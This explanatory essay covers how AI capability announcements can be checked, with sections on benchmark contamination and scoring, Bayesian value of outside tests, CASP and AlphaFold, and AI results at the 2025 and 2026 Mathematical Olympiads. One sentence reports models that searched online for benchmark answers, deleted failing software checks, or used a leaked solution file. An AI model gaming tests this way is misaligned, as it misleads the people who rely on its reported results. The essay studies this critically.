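# Verification mechanisms that make AI capability announcements credible

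## What a capability announcement claims and how it can mislead

A capability claim is a statement that a particular AI system can do a particular task at a stated level under stated conditions. Most well-known claims come from the companies that build the systems, in a blog post or press release on the day a new model comes out, usually with a test score. Outsiders often cannot check these claims because the model may still be private, the company may have run the test itself, or the post may leave out details needed to repeat the test. Several practices are meant to make such claims checkable. Some organisers hold contests on problems with no published answer, or keep their test questions secret. Some researchers publish their method before they have results. Outside organisations test models before release, some developers release the model itself for anyone to run, and in mathematics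 a computer program can check a proof line by line.

Journal articles used to define the state of the art in AI. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, studied 139 model releases by 11 developers in 2025 and concluded that company posts now largely define it, for researchers as well as the public. Of those releases, 112 highlighted at least one benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule used to compare AI systems. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) adds to this definition that a community of researchers typically chooses the benchmark as its shared standard. Many of the benchmarks in company posts don't meet that condition.

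### One announcement, taken apart

Suppose a company posts this. The company, the model and the benchmark are all invented.

> Heron 2, our new model, scores 91% on MathTrials, a new record. Heron now reasons like a research mathematician.

Suppose also that the 91% is accurate and Heron answered 182 of the 200 MathTrials questions correctly. The post can still mislead a reader about any of its five parts: the system, the task, the unstated conditions, the score, and the wider ability that the company infers from the score.

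First, an announcement can mislead readers about which system was tested. "Heron 2" is the name of a model, but the tested system was that model inside a harness, the software that supplies prompts, tools, memory and repeated calls. If the company's harness gave Heron a calculator and a routine for rechecking answers, and the public app has neither, then the 91% score belongs to a system the public can't use. Even the bare model can vary. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the government network formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, warns that providers may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities, for instance because one has compressed it to save money.

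The company also picked the task. It may have run twenty mathematics benchmarks and reported only the one where Heron came first. Baack and colleagues counted 231 benchmarks in the announcements they studied. Only one developer used 63.2% of them, and 38.5% appeared in only one release, so readers often can't find a rival's score on the same test. Different developers also said the same benchmark measured different abilities, depending on the story they were telling.

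Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, can also make an announcement misleading. If MathTrials has been on a public website for two years, Heron may have been trained on the questions. The company may not have intended this, since developers train models on huge web crawls that nobody reads through.

Conditions include how long the model could think, which tools it had and how many tries it got. Under best-of-n, a developer makes n attempts and reports or submits only the best one, so a system with many tries will succeed more often than a system with one. Published scores for the same model can also differ between sources. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a report on training an open language model, lists three scores for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B on the 2025 problems of AIME, an American school mathematics competition: 92.92 from Red Hat AI, 90.36 from NVIDIA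 and 89.48 from Li Auto. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on the Multi-challenge benchmark, NVIDIA reported 58.29, while the benchmark owner's leaderboard listed 45.34. None of these numbers has to be a mistake. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* explains that whoever runs a benchmark makes choices at every stage that can change the result, which makes any two scores hard to compare.

On a 200-question test, chance alone gives a score of 91% a margin of error of about four points either way, so a "record" over a rival at 88% could be luck. The scoring rule matters too. Under pass@k, a question counts as solved if any of k tries solves it, so the score can be higher than the average over tries. A model can also earn points without doing the task. NAAIMES lists models that searched for benchmark answers online, removed the software checks they were failing, or found a solution file left in the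 test environment.

Heron's 91% is a self-reported score, meaning that the system's developer both produced and published it. There is good evidence that such scores are mostly real, at least in coding. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) describes a rerun of coding benchmarks on many companies' models, using one carefully built harness for all of them. The rerun reproduced the published performance, within statistical error, for 61 of 66 pairs of model and benchmark. However, a rerun on the same questions can't detect contamination, because a model that memorised the answers will reproduce them.

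The company didn't test the remaining sentence, about research mathematicians. This last step can fail on its own. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive withdrew a post crediting GPT-5 with solving open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, because the model had found the solutions in older papers.

### Six questions

Most of these problems come to light when a reader puts six questions to the claim.

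1. Who chose the task? A developer who chooses can pick a favourable one. Company employees also write many of the tests: in the data of Baack and colleagues, 49.3% of the authors of benchmarks published in 2025 had industry affiliations, against 33.0% in academia.
2. Was the task unseen? The usual safeguard is a private test set, or held-out set: questions withheld from the public, and ideally from developers. The US standards agency NIST took this route with a programme that evaluates models on blind data, which PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes as a way to keep models from seeing the test in advance.
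3. Who ran the test? It may be the developer or a third-party evaluator, an organisation other than the developer that tests the system or checks the developer's tests.
4. Who graded it? "Blind assessment" can mean that the system had not seen the answers, that the graders did not know whose work they were grading, or both, and the two protect against different things. Increasingly the grader is another language model, and NAAIMES advises evaluators to check such graders against human judgement on a sample.
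5. Did the developer disclose attempts and cost? Even the people who design benchmarks rarely do. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) reports that none of the eight papers it audited on agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools) gave the cost of running the models, and none described the harness completely.
6. Can others repeat it? For that they need access to the model, plus the exact version, the settings, the code and ideally the full logs. In January 2026, when it published draft guidance on the subject, NIST, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, wrote that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation "are only beginning to emerge".

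The second and sixth questions are in tension. Keeping test questions secret prevents them from being seen in advance, but it also prevents outsiders from checking them for errors or rerunning the test on their own. As a compromise, Esposito and Zhang (2026) propose in *The Benchmark Ceiling* to protect the questions and publish the procedure, with independent governance over both. They argue that openness about individual questions lowers a benchmark's validity, while openness about procedure raises it.

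### How much a check is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, puts a figure on the value of a check. In its odds form:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(evidence if true) / P(evidence if false)

Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 50% means odds of 1 to 1 and 75% means odds of 3 to 1. The prior odds are the reader's odds before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the reader's odds after seeing it.

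The numbers in this example are invented. A reader starts at even odds that Heron can solve problems like those in MathTrials. Companies announce such an ability 90% of the time when they have it and 45% of the time when they don't, out of haste or optimism. The announcement is therefore twice as likely if the ability is real (0.90 / 0.45 = 2), which moves the reader to odds of 2 to 1, or 67%. If the reader instead learns that Heron passed an outside test, which a capable system passes 90% of the time and an incapable one 3% of the time, the ratio is 30 and the reader moves from even odds to 97%.

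Nearly all of that difference comes from the bottom of the fraction. If companies announced true abilities 100% of the time instead of 90%, and still announced false ones 45% of the time, the reader would end at 69%. The test is persuasive because an incapable system seldom passes, and the first five questions are mostly meant to find ways it could. If some of the test questions leaked and an incapable system now passes 30% of the time, the ratio drops from 30 to 3 and the reader ends at 75%, only a little higher than after the bare announcement.

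A sceptic who gives the claim a 10% chance of being true would move to 18% after the announcement alone and to 77% if the model passed the sound test, so verification narrows disagreement but doesn't end it. A failed test would lower the estimate of a reader who started at even odds to about 9%, provided the company couldn't hide the failure.

The strength of separate pieces of evidence multiplies only if they can go wrong for separate reasons. If one high score on a public benchmark doubles the odds that a model has the claimed capability, five high scores on five benchmarks would multiply the odds by 32 if they were independent, but by much less if one web crawl in the training data contained all five sets of questions.

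Esposito and Zhang have a formal model of the same problem. They write a benchmark score as

s = q + ξ + ε/B

where q is the system's true quality, ξ is systematic bias (leaked questions, or training aimed at the test), ε is random noise and B is the benchmark's validity, meaning how well its questions separate the best current models. More questions will average out noise but won't remove bias. B also falls with time even if nobody cheats. A question separates models best when its difficulty is close to what the strongest ones can manage, and once every model answers it, a right answer is equally likely from a strong system and a weaker one. In Bayesian terms its ratio has gone to 1. A high score can therefore lose meaning over the years although everyone computed it correctly.

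### From a score to an ability

The 97% above applies only to the narrow claim that Heron can solve problems like those in the test. "Reasons like a research mathematician" is a different hypothesis and needs its own fraction. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a system with that ability would pass 90% of the time and one without it 60%, since exam problems, unlike research problems, have short known answers. The ratio is 1.5, so the reader's confidence rises from 50% to 60%. Tighter secrecy and stricter grading would barely help, because the exam tests a different ability.

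*Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reduces the assessment of a claim to asking what exactly someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. The brief is based on a longer paper by Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), *Measurement to Meaning*, which borrows the distinction between criteria and constructs from psychological testing. A criterion, such as accuracy on the questions in a given algebra textbook, can be measured directly, while a construct, such as mathematical reasoning, is an abstraction that can be measured only through proxies.

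One example is a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students. Someone might infer from that result that the system can also answer textbook linear algebra questions. This inference goes from one criterion to another, and anyone can check it by testing whether the first score predicts the second. Inferring that the system has reached human-expert-level mathematical reasoning requires far more support, because that is a claim about a construct, an ability that can't be measured directly.

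The same thing happens with GPQA, a respected set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A high score is fairly direct evidence that a system can answer such questions. It is weaker evidence that the system can answer specialised science questions without options to choose from, and weaker still as evidence of general reasoning. Yet Stanford HAI finds that people often use GPQA as evidence of general reasoning, and cites Anthropic's description of Claude as having "graduate-level reasoning capabilities".

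Salaudeen and colleagues don't conclude that such tests are useless, and they quote the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who wrote in 1955: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." An imperfect test can support a modest claim. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2022) criticize sweeping claims more harshly in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. They compare benchmarks of "general" ability to a children's-book museum billed as showing everything in the world, and argue that a finite, specific collection of tasks cannot represent an unlimited ability.

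*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the two classic requirements for supporting a broad claim like the one about Heron. Different tests of mathematical reasoning should agree with one another (convergent validity), and the pattern of agreement should distinguish mathematical reasoning from other abilities (discriminant validity). The second requirement is harder to meet for AI. If newer models improve at everything together, their mathematics scores will also correlate with their vocabulary scores, so agreement among mathematics tests is weak evidence about mathematics in particular.

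Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a new book on benchmarks, thinks benchmarks are fundamentally broken but not beyond repair, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). Hardt also calls them "the mistake that made machine learning", because they drove decades of progress on very little theory. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt credits benchmarks with producing model rankings that tend to carry over from one dataset to another, even though the scores don't. Koyejo's *Compass and certificate* gives the standard example. When researchers built a new test set in 2019 for ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the order of the models hardly changed.

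Hardt doubts even claims about how language models rank, such as "a new record" in Heron's announcement, though that might seem the safer half of the announcement. Nobody outside the company knows what a model trained on, so a worse model may rank higher because it "crammed better for the test". Hardt proposes giving every model the same practice material before comparing them, but outsiders seldom have enough access to a commercial model to do this.

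The claim that a model "reasons like a research mathematician" is about both its level of ability and a construct, mathematical reasoning. Benchmark scores support these two kinds of claim least well. Koyejo argues that this is acceptable for developers, who use scores as a compass during development and lose a training run if the compass misleads them. A regulator or a hospital needs something closer to a certificate, because other people suffer the consequences of a wrong decision. Such certificates exist for medical devices and aircraft, but Koyejo writes that we mostly do not yet know how to build one for open-ended AI systems.

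## AlphaFold and blind prediction at the CASP contest

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into three-dimensional structures. Finding a structure by experiment can take years, while the sequence of amino acids is easy to obtain, so biologists have tried for half a century to compute the structure from the sequence. In the early 1990s several groups reported rapid progress, but their methods didn't do as well in practice as they had reported. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021) write in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* that some of the reported successes might have been "postdiction", meaning that the researchers already knew the structure. In 1994 a group led by John Moult of the University of Maryland started a contest to rule this out, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), which has run every two years since.

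### How the contest works

An experimental laboratory that has just solved a protein structure, or is about to, keeps it unpublished for a few months and gives the CASP organisers the amino acid sequence, which they post as a "target". Research teams usually have three weeks to submit a computed structure and automatic servers have 72 hours, according to *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021), the organisers' overview of the 2020 round. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental structures. Both groups work blind, since predictors haven't seen the experimental structures and assessors see only a group number on each entry. Afterwards the organisers publish all the predictions and scores.

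The main score is the global distance test, or GDT. A program lays the predicted structure over the experimental one and measures how far one particular carbon atom in each amino acid is from its experimental position. It works out the percentage of these atoms that fall within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre) and averages the four percentages:

GDT = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4

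A prediction with 60% of the atoms within 1 ångström, 85% within 2, 95% within 4 and all of them within 8 would score 85. Very roughly, a score of 20 means a largely random structure and 50 means the overall shape is right. Above 80, the details are increasingly right too. Lupas and colleagues, who were assessors in 2020, estimated that an experimental structure would score about 95. The organisers estimated about 90, because experiments also have errors.

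### AlphaFold 2 in 2020

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, first entered CASP in 2018. Its system, AlphaFold, ranked highest overall but had the best prediction for only about a third of the targets. For the 2020 round, CASP14, DeepMind entered a redesigned system, AlphaFold 2. That year 97 research groups took part, and experimental laboratories supplied 52 structures, which the assessors divided into 96 units and scored separately.

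AlphaFold 2's median GDT was 92.4. Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi (2021) report in *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* that its median was 87 on the hardest targets, which have no detectable resemblance to any known structure. The first AlphaFold scored 58.9 in that category, and the best system of 2016 scored about 40.

The other teams were a long way behind. On the hardest targets, AlphaFold 2 usually scored above 80, while the next-best prediction scored below 60. Another group did better on only four targets. CASP also ranks groups by z-score, which measures how many standard deviations a group's result on a target is above the average entry. *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* reports total z-scores across all targets of 244.0 for AlphaFold 2 and 92.1 for the runner-up.

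AlphaFold 2 scored below 70 on five targets. Three were parts of larger complexes, in which neighbouring molecules can change a protein's shape, and CASP hadn't told the predictors about the neighbours. Researchers had determined the structures of the other two with nuclear magnetic resonance, which may be less accurate than X-ray crystallography. For one target solved this way, the best predictions fitted the raw data better than the official structure did, so the official structure may have been wrong.

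### From suspicion to acceptance

The assessors were suspicious at first. In August 2020, when they knew DeepMind only as group 427, the assessor Nick Grishin told a meeting that "either this group is close to solving the folding problem or they cheated somehow".

Lupas and colleagues proposed a further test. For almost a decade they had held X-ray data on a membrane protein but could not work out its structure. A sufficiently accurate prediction can supply the information that such data lack. Nobody knew the structure, so it could not have been leaked. With Group 427's predictions, the researchers solved it readily, while the other entries had the overall shape right but too many local errors to be much help. The test all but excluded cheating, which was the most likely way for an incapable system to score 92 at CASP.

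By the end of the conference Moult was calling the problem solved for single protein chains, and Lupas and colleagues describe this as the consensus. Some scientists objected to the word "solved", arguing that AlphaFold 2 uses the sequences of related proteins, which a real protein doesn't have when it folds, and that it predicts the final structure without explaining how the chain gets there. Neither Lupas and colleagues nor Bouatta and colleagues dispute the scores, but they weigh these objections differently. Lupas and colleagues call them semantic, while Bouatta and colleagues take them more seriously and compare structure prediction to a powerful new experimental technique that doesn't by itself explain folding.

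### What stayed open until 2021

The blind result immediately established that DeepMind could compute structures of near-experimental accuracy for most single proteins of the kind CASP collects. It also showed that AlphaFold 2's error estimates were good. Each prediction included estimates of how far off its parts might be, and these estimates scored 0.91 out of a possible 1.

The contest didn't establish how the system worked or whether anyone else could get the same results. CASP expects conference speakers to describe their methods as fully as a published paper would, and the organisers write that DeepMind fell short of this. They encourage teams to release code but can't require it. DeepMind had also entered as a research team, without an automatic server, so the scores couldn't show how much the people running the program had contributed. It was also unclear how much computing power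 the system needed. In May 2021 Lupas and colleagues were still inferring the method from a conference talk and other experts' opinions.

That summer DeepMind published the full method in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, released the code, and opened a database of predicted structures with the European Molecular Biology Laboratory. DeepMind's own, much larger benchmark revealed a weakness that CASP had missed. Accuracy dropped when fewer than about 30 related sequences were available, whereas on the hardest CASP14 targets it hadn't depended on the number of sequences. Bouatta and colleagues found that the public version could apparently handle full-length proteins, though it still had trouble predicting how their separate sections fit together.

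*Tertiary structure assessment at CASP15* (Simpkin, Mesdaghi and colleagues, 2023) reports that no single group stood out at the next CASP, in 2022, and that most of the top groups used AlphaFold 2 in some way. This is about as strong as confirmation of a method gets, because rivals ran it themselves and did well when tested against a new set of secret answers.

The CASP organisers doubt that the delay did much harm. They point out that DeepMind never released code for its 2018 entry, yet other groups had substantially surpassed it by 2020. By the time they wrote, David Baker's group was reporting accuracy similar to AlphaFold 2's with its own system. This is a fair point about scientific progress but a weaker one about verification, because another group's success shows that such accuracy is possible but leaves open whether the original program does everything its developer says.

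### AlphaFold 3, published without code

DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs published AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* in May 2024, extending the method from proteins to DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. This time the announcement had no CASP result to support it. The accuracy figures came from the developers' own benchmark, and they published the paper without code.

Outsiders could use a web server, which allowed ten predictions a day and accepted only certain small molecules. *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, an open letter to *Nature* by Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues, objected that nobody could test one of the paper's central claims, about new drug-like molecules, because the server wouldn't accept them. One of the signatories, Roland Dunbrack, had reviewed the paper for *Nature* and had repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. Wankowicz and colleagues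 thought this level of disclosure suitable for a company website but not for a scientific journal. More than 1,000 scientists signed the letter, according to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst limited accessibility stirs outcry from researchers*.

*Nature*'s editor in chief, Magdalena Skipper, defended the decision in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). She said that the journal accepts exceptions to its code policy, that it weighs matters such as biosecurity, and that reviewers in such cases receive pseudocode, an outline of the program in structured prose. The letter had already argued that turning the pseudocode into a working program would take months, and that even then nobody could fully check it against the original. According to ASBMB's *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*, a *Nature* editorial of 22 May argued that publishing papers from the private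 sector itself promotes verification.

DeepMind conceded before the journal did. After more than 500 people had signed, it promised to release the model for academic use within six months. The code came out on 11 November 2024 (Goddard, 2024, *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*). Anyone could download it for non-commercial use, but only academics could get the weights, the learned parameters the code needs to make useful predictions, and they had to apply. By contrast, developers of open-weight language models let anyone download the weights.

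By then AlphaFold 3 had already been through a blind test. In the 2024 round, CASP16, Arne Elofsson's group at Stockholm University entered predictions from the public AlphaFold 3 web server. In *AlphaFold3 at CASP16*, Elofsson (2025) found that AlphaFold 3 was slightly better than AlphaFold 2 on protein complexes, but that the advantage disappeared when AlphaFold 2 generated a very large number of candidate structures for each target.

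Outsiders can therefore check a system's accuracy without its code if they have questions with secret answers and a way to submit them, such as a web server that accepts those questions. They need the code and weights to test thousands of cases, find out where the method fails, or see whether a published description matches the program. AlphaFold 2 had a blind result when DeepMind announced it, and specialists believed the accuracy claim within months, before they could run the system. AlphaFold 3 was announced with neither a blind result nor code, so readers had to rely on the developers' figures and a peer review done without the program.

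### What recent rounds found

CASP16, the latest round with a published assessment, had 101 targets. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025) write in their overview, *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, that things "seem to have stalled". Predictions for single proteins are probably about as close to experiment as experimental error allows, so for them this is no criticism. Complexes of antibodies with their targets remained difficult to predict, and results for molecules that switch between several shapes were mostly poor.

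AlphaFold 3 did better than every team that entered on small molecules, the subject of the 2024 dispute. About half of its predictions were within 1 ångström, a standard the organisers consider realistic for chemists choosing what to make next. But the test used well-known drug targets, and a separate study found that such methods do far worse on unfamiliar targets.

RNA was the clearest failure. AI methods were no better than traditional ones, and both did very badly when no related structure was known. CASP, which had confirmed DeepMind's surprising claim in 2020, cited this result in its call for new targets as evidence against claims that deep learning had already solved the structures of RNA and DNA.

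CASP (2026) chose the categories for its 2026 round to focus on problems where AI methods still fail, including antibody complexes and RNA. Predictions closed in September and the conference opened in Rome on 30 November. That day Mao and Yang (2026) reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin had taken several first places, including one for antibody complexes. The team's system runs several prediction engines side by side and selects among their results. The news came from the supercomputing centre, one of the winners, and the report gives ranks without scores, so readers can't tell from it whether the antibody problem is any closer to being solved.

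### Why CASP is hard to copy

CASP has inspired other contests. *Blind Evaluation of Hybrid Protein Structure Analysis Methods based on Cross-Linking* names CAPRI, for protein complexes, and CAMEO, which tests prediction servers automatically. Like CASP, both deal with protein structure, a field that meets three conditions rarely met elsewhere.

The hardest requirement to meet is a steady supply of answers that exist but are still secret. In most fields the answer to a good question is either published or unknown. Structural biologists constantly determine new structures and publish them some time later, which has let CASP collect 1,300 targets over sixteen rounds. Providers have to keep the data out of papers, preprints and conference talks until the predictions are in, and in return CASP invites them to co-author a journal article. First Proof, a later contest in mathematics, also depended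 on people withholding answers they already had.

Suitable prediction targets become scarcer as AI improves. CASP now tells laboratories that a structure is probably too easy to use if AlphaFold 3 can produce a good model of it, and the organisers say good sets of targets have become harder to get.

Expert judgement is a poor substitute for experimental structures in assessing predictions, as CASP found early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Its members pooled predictions for ten coronavirus proteins of unknown structure and used dozens of accuracy-estimation methods to pick the best. Laboratories later solved two of the structures, and DeepMind's predictions for them were by far the most accurate. Only one method had ranked a DeepMind prediction first, and only for one protein.

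A contest also needs a score that people accept. CASP has used GDT since its third contest, so results can be compared across decades. GDT works because most targets have one well-defined structure. It works less well for molecules with several shapes, since a prediction that matches none of the known shapes may be a real one that no experiment has observed yet.

Finally, the organiser has to be neutral. CASP bars assessors from competing in the categories they judge, and the US National Institutes of Health sponsors it. But CASP's ties to competitors have grown closer. Its scientific advisory board includes Baker and DeepMind's John Jumper, who presented AlphaFold 2 at the 2020 conference. According to a forum post by boboviz (2025) relaying a story from the news site STAT, Moult told STAT in July 2025 that DeepMind would make a one-time gift to fund CASP for about twelve months. None of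 this is evidence of favouritism, which would be hard to hide because CASP publishes every prediction alongside its score.

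## Official grading of AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad

A short program can score a protein structure, but a proof in ordinary language needs a grader who can follow the argument and decide how much credit to give if it is flawed. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) already has such graders, called coordinators. Contestants sit two exams of four and a half hours, each with three new problems. Coordinators mark every proof out of 7 against an official marking scheme, for a maximum total of 42. Because the problems are new, a model that finished training before the exam can't have memorised the solutions.

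In 2024 two Google DeepMind systems scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal. They needed two to three days of computation, and experts had to translate the problems into formal languages such as Lean, which allows a program to check every step of a proof. A year later two companies announced gold-level scores for models that read and wrote ordinary English.

### Two announcements in July 2025

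The 2025 olympiad, in Australia, held its closing ceremony on Saturday 19 July. Shortly afterwards, the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei posted on X that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems, for 35 points. That was the cutoff for gold, which 67 of the 630 contestants won, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). Wei said the model had kept to the students' time limits without tools or internet access. He also wrote that three former IMO medallists had independently graded each proof (quoted in AFP, 2025). OpenAI put the proofs online.

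On the Monday, Google DeepMind announced that a version of its Gemini model had earned the same score on the same five problems. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, wrote that IMO coordinators had graded and certified the result by the criteria they used for students. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the 35 points and called the solutions "astonishing in many respects". DeepMind published its proofs too.

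The companies then argued about when to announce their results. GDN Online reported that the IMO had asked the developers it was working with to wait until 28 July, but let them go ahead on Monday 21 July. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said his company had respected a request that all AI labs wait until experts had verified the results and the students had received their acclaim. OpenAI's Noam Brown, quoted in a blog post by Willison (2025), replied that an IMO board member had asked OpenAI to wait only until after the award ceremony, and that it had done so.

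Both accounts can be true, since OpenAI wasn't one of the cooperating companies. Brown said the IMO had invited OpenAI to a version of the contest in Lean about two months earlier. OpenAI declined because it was working on proofs in ordinary language. Nobody offered it another option, though Brown didn't claim that OpenAI had asked for one.

People at the olympiad were unhappy with more than one company. In the blog post *IMO 2025*, sragavan99 (2025), a volunteer who helped set and grade the problems, objected that the first announcement came within an hour of the students getting their medals. At dinner that night, employees of another AI company brought laptops over to graders and asked them to mark their model's solutions on the spot.

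The other argument was about marking. In an interview reproduced in BusinessGhana's *OpenAI and Google outdo the mathletes but not each other*, Thang Luong, who led DeepMind's entry, pointed out that the IMO has its own grading guideline. *Did OpenAI Win Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad?* (Jackson, 2025) reported his view that nobody could verify OpenAI's claim to a gold medal because its graders hadn't used that guideline. Luong was a competitor, but the scoring gives his objection some support. The gold cutoff was 35 points, so OpenAI would have dropped to silver if a coordinator had taken a single point off any of its five proofs.

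### What the IMO certified

In a note at the end of DeepMind's announcement, Luong and Lockhart wrote that the IMO had confirmed the submitted answers were complete and correct, but that its review did not extend to "validating our system, processes, or underlying model". Dolinar, the IMO president, was more specific in a statement quoted in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, saying that the organisation could not validate how much computing power the companies had used, whether humans had been involved, or whether anyone could reproduce the results.

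The certificate therefore covered only the marks, since DeepMind, like OpenAI, had run the test itself on its own machines. Some graders also objected to the word "official". One of them, sragavan99, called claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best", arguing that consulting a couple of coordinators is different from going through a channel that all the senior officials have endorsed. sragavan99 did not name a company, and Dolinar's public confirmation makes it hard to argue that DeepMind's score of 35 lacked the IMO's backing.

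Terence Tao, a UCLA mathematician who won an IMO gold medal as a child, explained on Mastodon why the missing information matters. He imagined a team leader who changes the rules for human contestants. The leader might give them days for each problem, rewrite the questions in an easier form, allow textbooks and the internet, let all six students work together, or steer them away from dead ends. The leader might also submit only the best of six solutions, or quietly withdraw the team if none was good enough. Students who would struggle to win bronze under normal conditions might reliably win gold under some of these. Tao declined to comment on any self-reported result whose method the company hadn't disclosed before the contest, and said his remarks weren't aimed at any particular result.

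In 2025, Luong and Lockhart disclosed that Gemini explored several solutions in parallel and combined them, that it had access to a curated collection of good solutions to other problems, and that its instructions included general tips for olympiad questions. They didn't disclose how many solutions it explored or at what cost. OpenAI disclosed less. Running many attempts at once isn't cheating, and a system that can do it for its users does have the ability. But the certificate doesn't show whether a score took one attempt or a thousand.

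Human help is a more serious concern here than at CASP, where no expert could have worked out a protein's structure by hand to near-experimental accuracy. Five students had perfect scores at the 2025 Olympiad, and OpenAI employs many former contestants, so a correct proof is weaker evidence that a model produced it unaided. The IMO had no way to know whether anyone had helped either model, though neither Dolinar nor Tao alleged that anyone had.

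### Whether the certificate changed anything

Both companies published their proofs, so other people could check the grading. In *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, Marcus complained that neither company had explained why its system worked, but accepted that both had solved problems 1 to 5. The proofs differed in style. The computer scientist Ernest Davis thought DeepMind's could go into a textbook with little editing, and compared OpenAI's to an informal talk by an inexperienced speaker. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* also treats the certified and uncertified results alike. No later grader appears to have taken points off OpenAI's proofs.

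The official grading didn't change the result, but it meant that readers who can't judge a proof didn't have to rely on OpenAI's choice of graders. It also settled whether a clumsy step would lose a point, which mattered for a score at the cutoff. Publishing the proofs gave most of the same assurance to anyone able to read them. On the questions Dolinar listed, readers had to trust both companies equally.

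Some outside evidence comes from *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, in which Huang and Yang built a harness that makes a model check and revise its own proofs. They applied it to the 2025 problems with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 were public before the contest, so they could not have trained on the solutions. If commercial models could reach gold with a good harness, secret human help is a less plausible explanation for the success of stronger unreleased models. The result doesn't confirm OpenAI's statement that its own model worked without such a harness.

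Epoch AI raised a different objection, which better grading wouldn't have resolved. The five solved problems happened to be no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything a system had solved, and only six contestants got full marks on it. Both companies' scores of 35 were correct, but Epoch AI thought they revealed little about progress.

### The 2026 olympiad

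At the next olympiad, held in Shanghai in July 2026, the first AI results announced were perfect scores. Huawei announced 42 out of 42 for its system Celia, and Xiaohongshu, the social media company known in English as RedNote, announced the same score for its model dots-note-3.0. Seven of the 666 human contestants also scored 42, according to GMA's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*.

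According to Xiaohongshu, companies received the problems only after the students had taken the exam, had to submit within a time limit, and could not intervene while the model worked. The IMO's organisers then graded the solutions. This procedure is more detailed than what was made public in 2025, but Xiaohongshu was itself an entrant, and it doesn't mention anyone monitoring the machines. Dots-note-3.0 was still in beta, but Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* a promise to release it openly "in the near future", which would let outsiders test it.

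Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, also posted unofficial results on LinkedIn, reporting that four models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, had each scored 42 on the same problems. An outsider ran that test, an assurance the IMO's certificate can't offer, but the news report gives no details of who marked the proofs.

Nvidia also entered officially, with a system based on its open model Nemotron 3 Ultra, and scored 30, just above the gold cutoff of 29. Its score was lower than the Chinese companies', but Nvidia published far more about how the system produced its result, including the system's assessments of its own proofs.

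### How far self-grading was off

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes the process. For each problem, three versions of the model together wrote 384 proofs in the first round. Two of the versions then judged every proof eight times each, and the system accepted a proof only if it was judged complete and correct all 16 times. If none passed, the system revised the most promising ones, for up to eight rounds. Finally, the three versions graded each finalist another 48 times on the IMO's scale of 0 to 7, and the system submitted the proof with the highest average. The whole run used 2.31 billion tokens (the word fragments language models read and write) and the equivalent of about 4,800 hours on a single chip.

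When time ran out, the system's internal estimate of its total was roughly 32 points. After the contest, the researchers had a jury of three models from other companies, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, grade the proofs, and the jury's total was also roughly 32. The official total was 30, with full marks on four problems and one point each on problems 3 and 6. The grades differed only on those two problems, where both sets of AI graders had given flawed proofs too much credit.

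Nvidia's result earned a gold medal under both its own grading and the official grading. But its own grading was two points too high, and its official score was only one point above the gold cutoff. With the same bias, a slightly weaker system with an official score of 28 would have had a self-graded score of 30, and its developer would have announced a gold medal it hadn't won.

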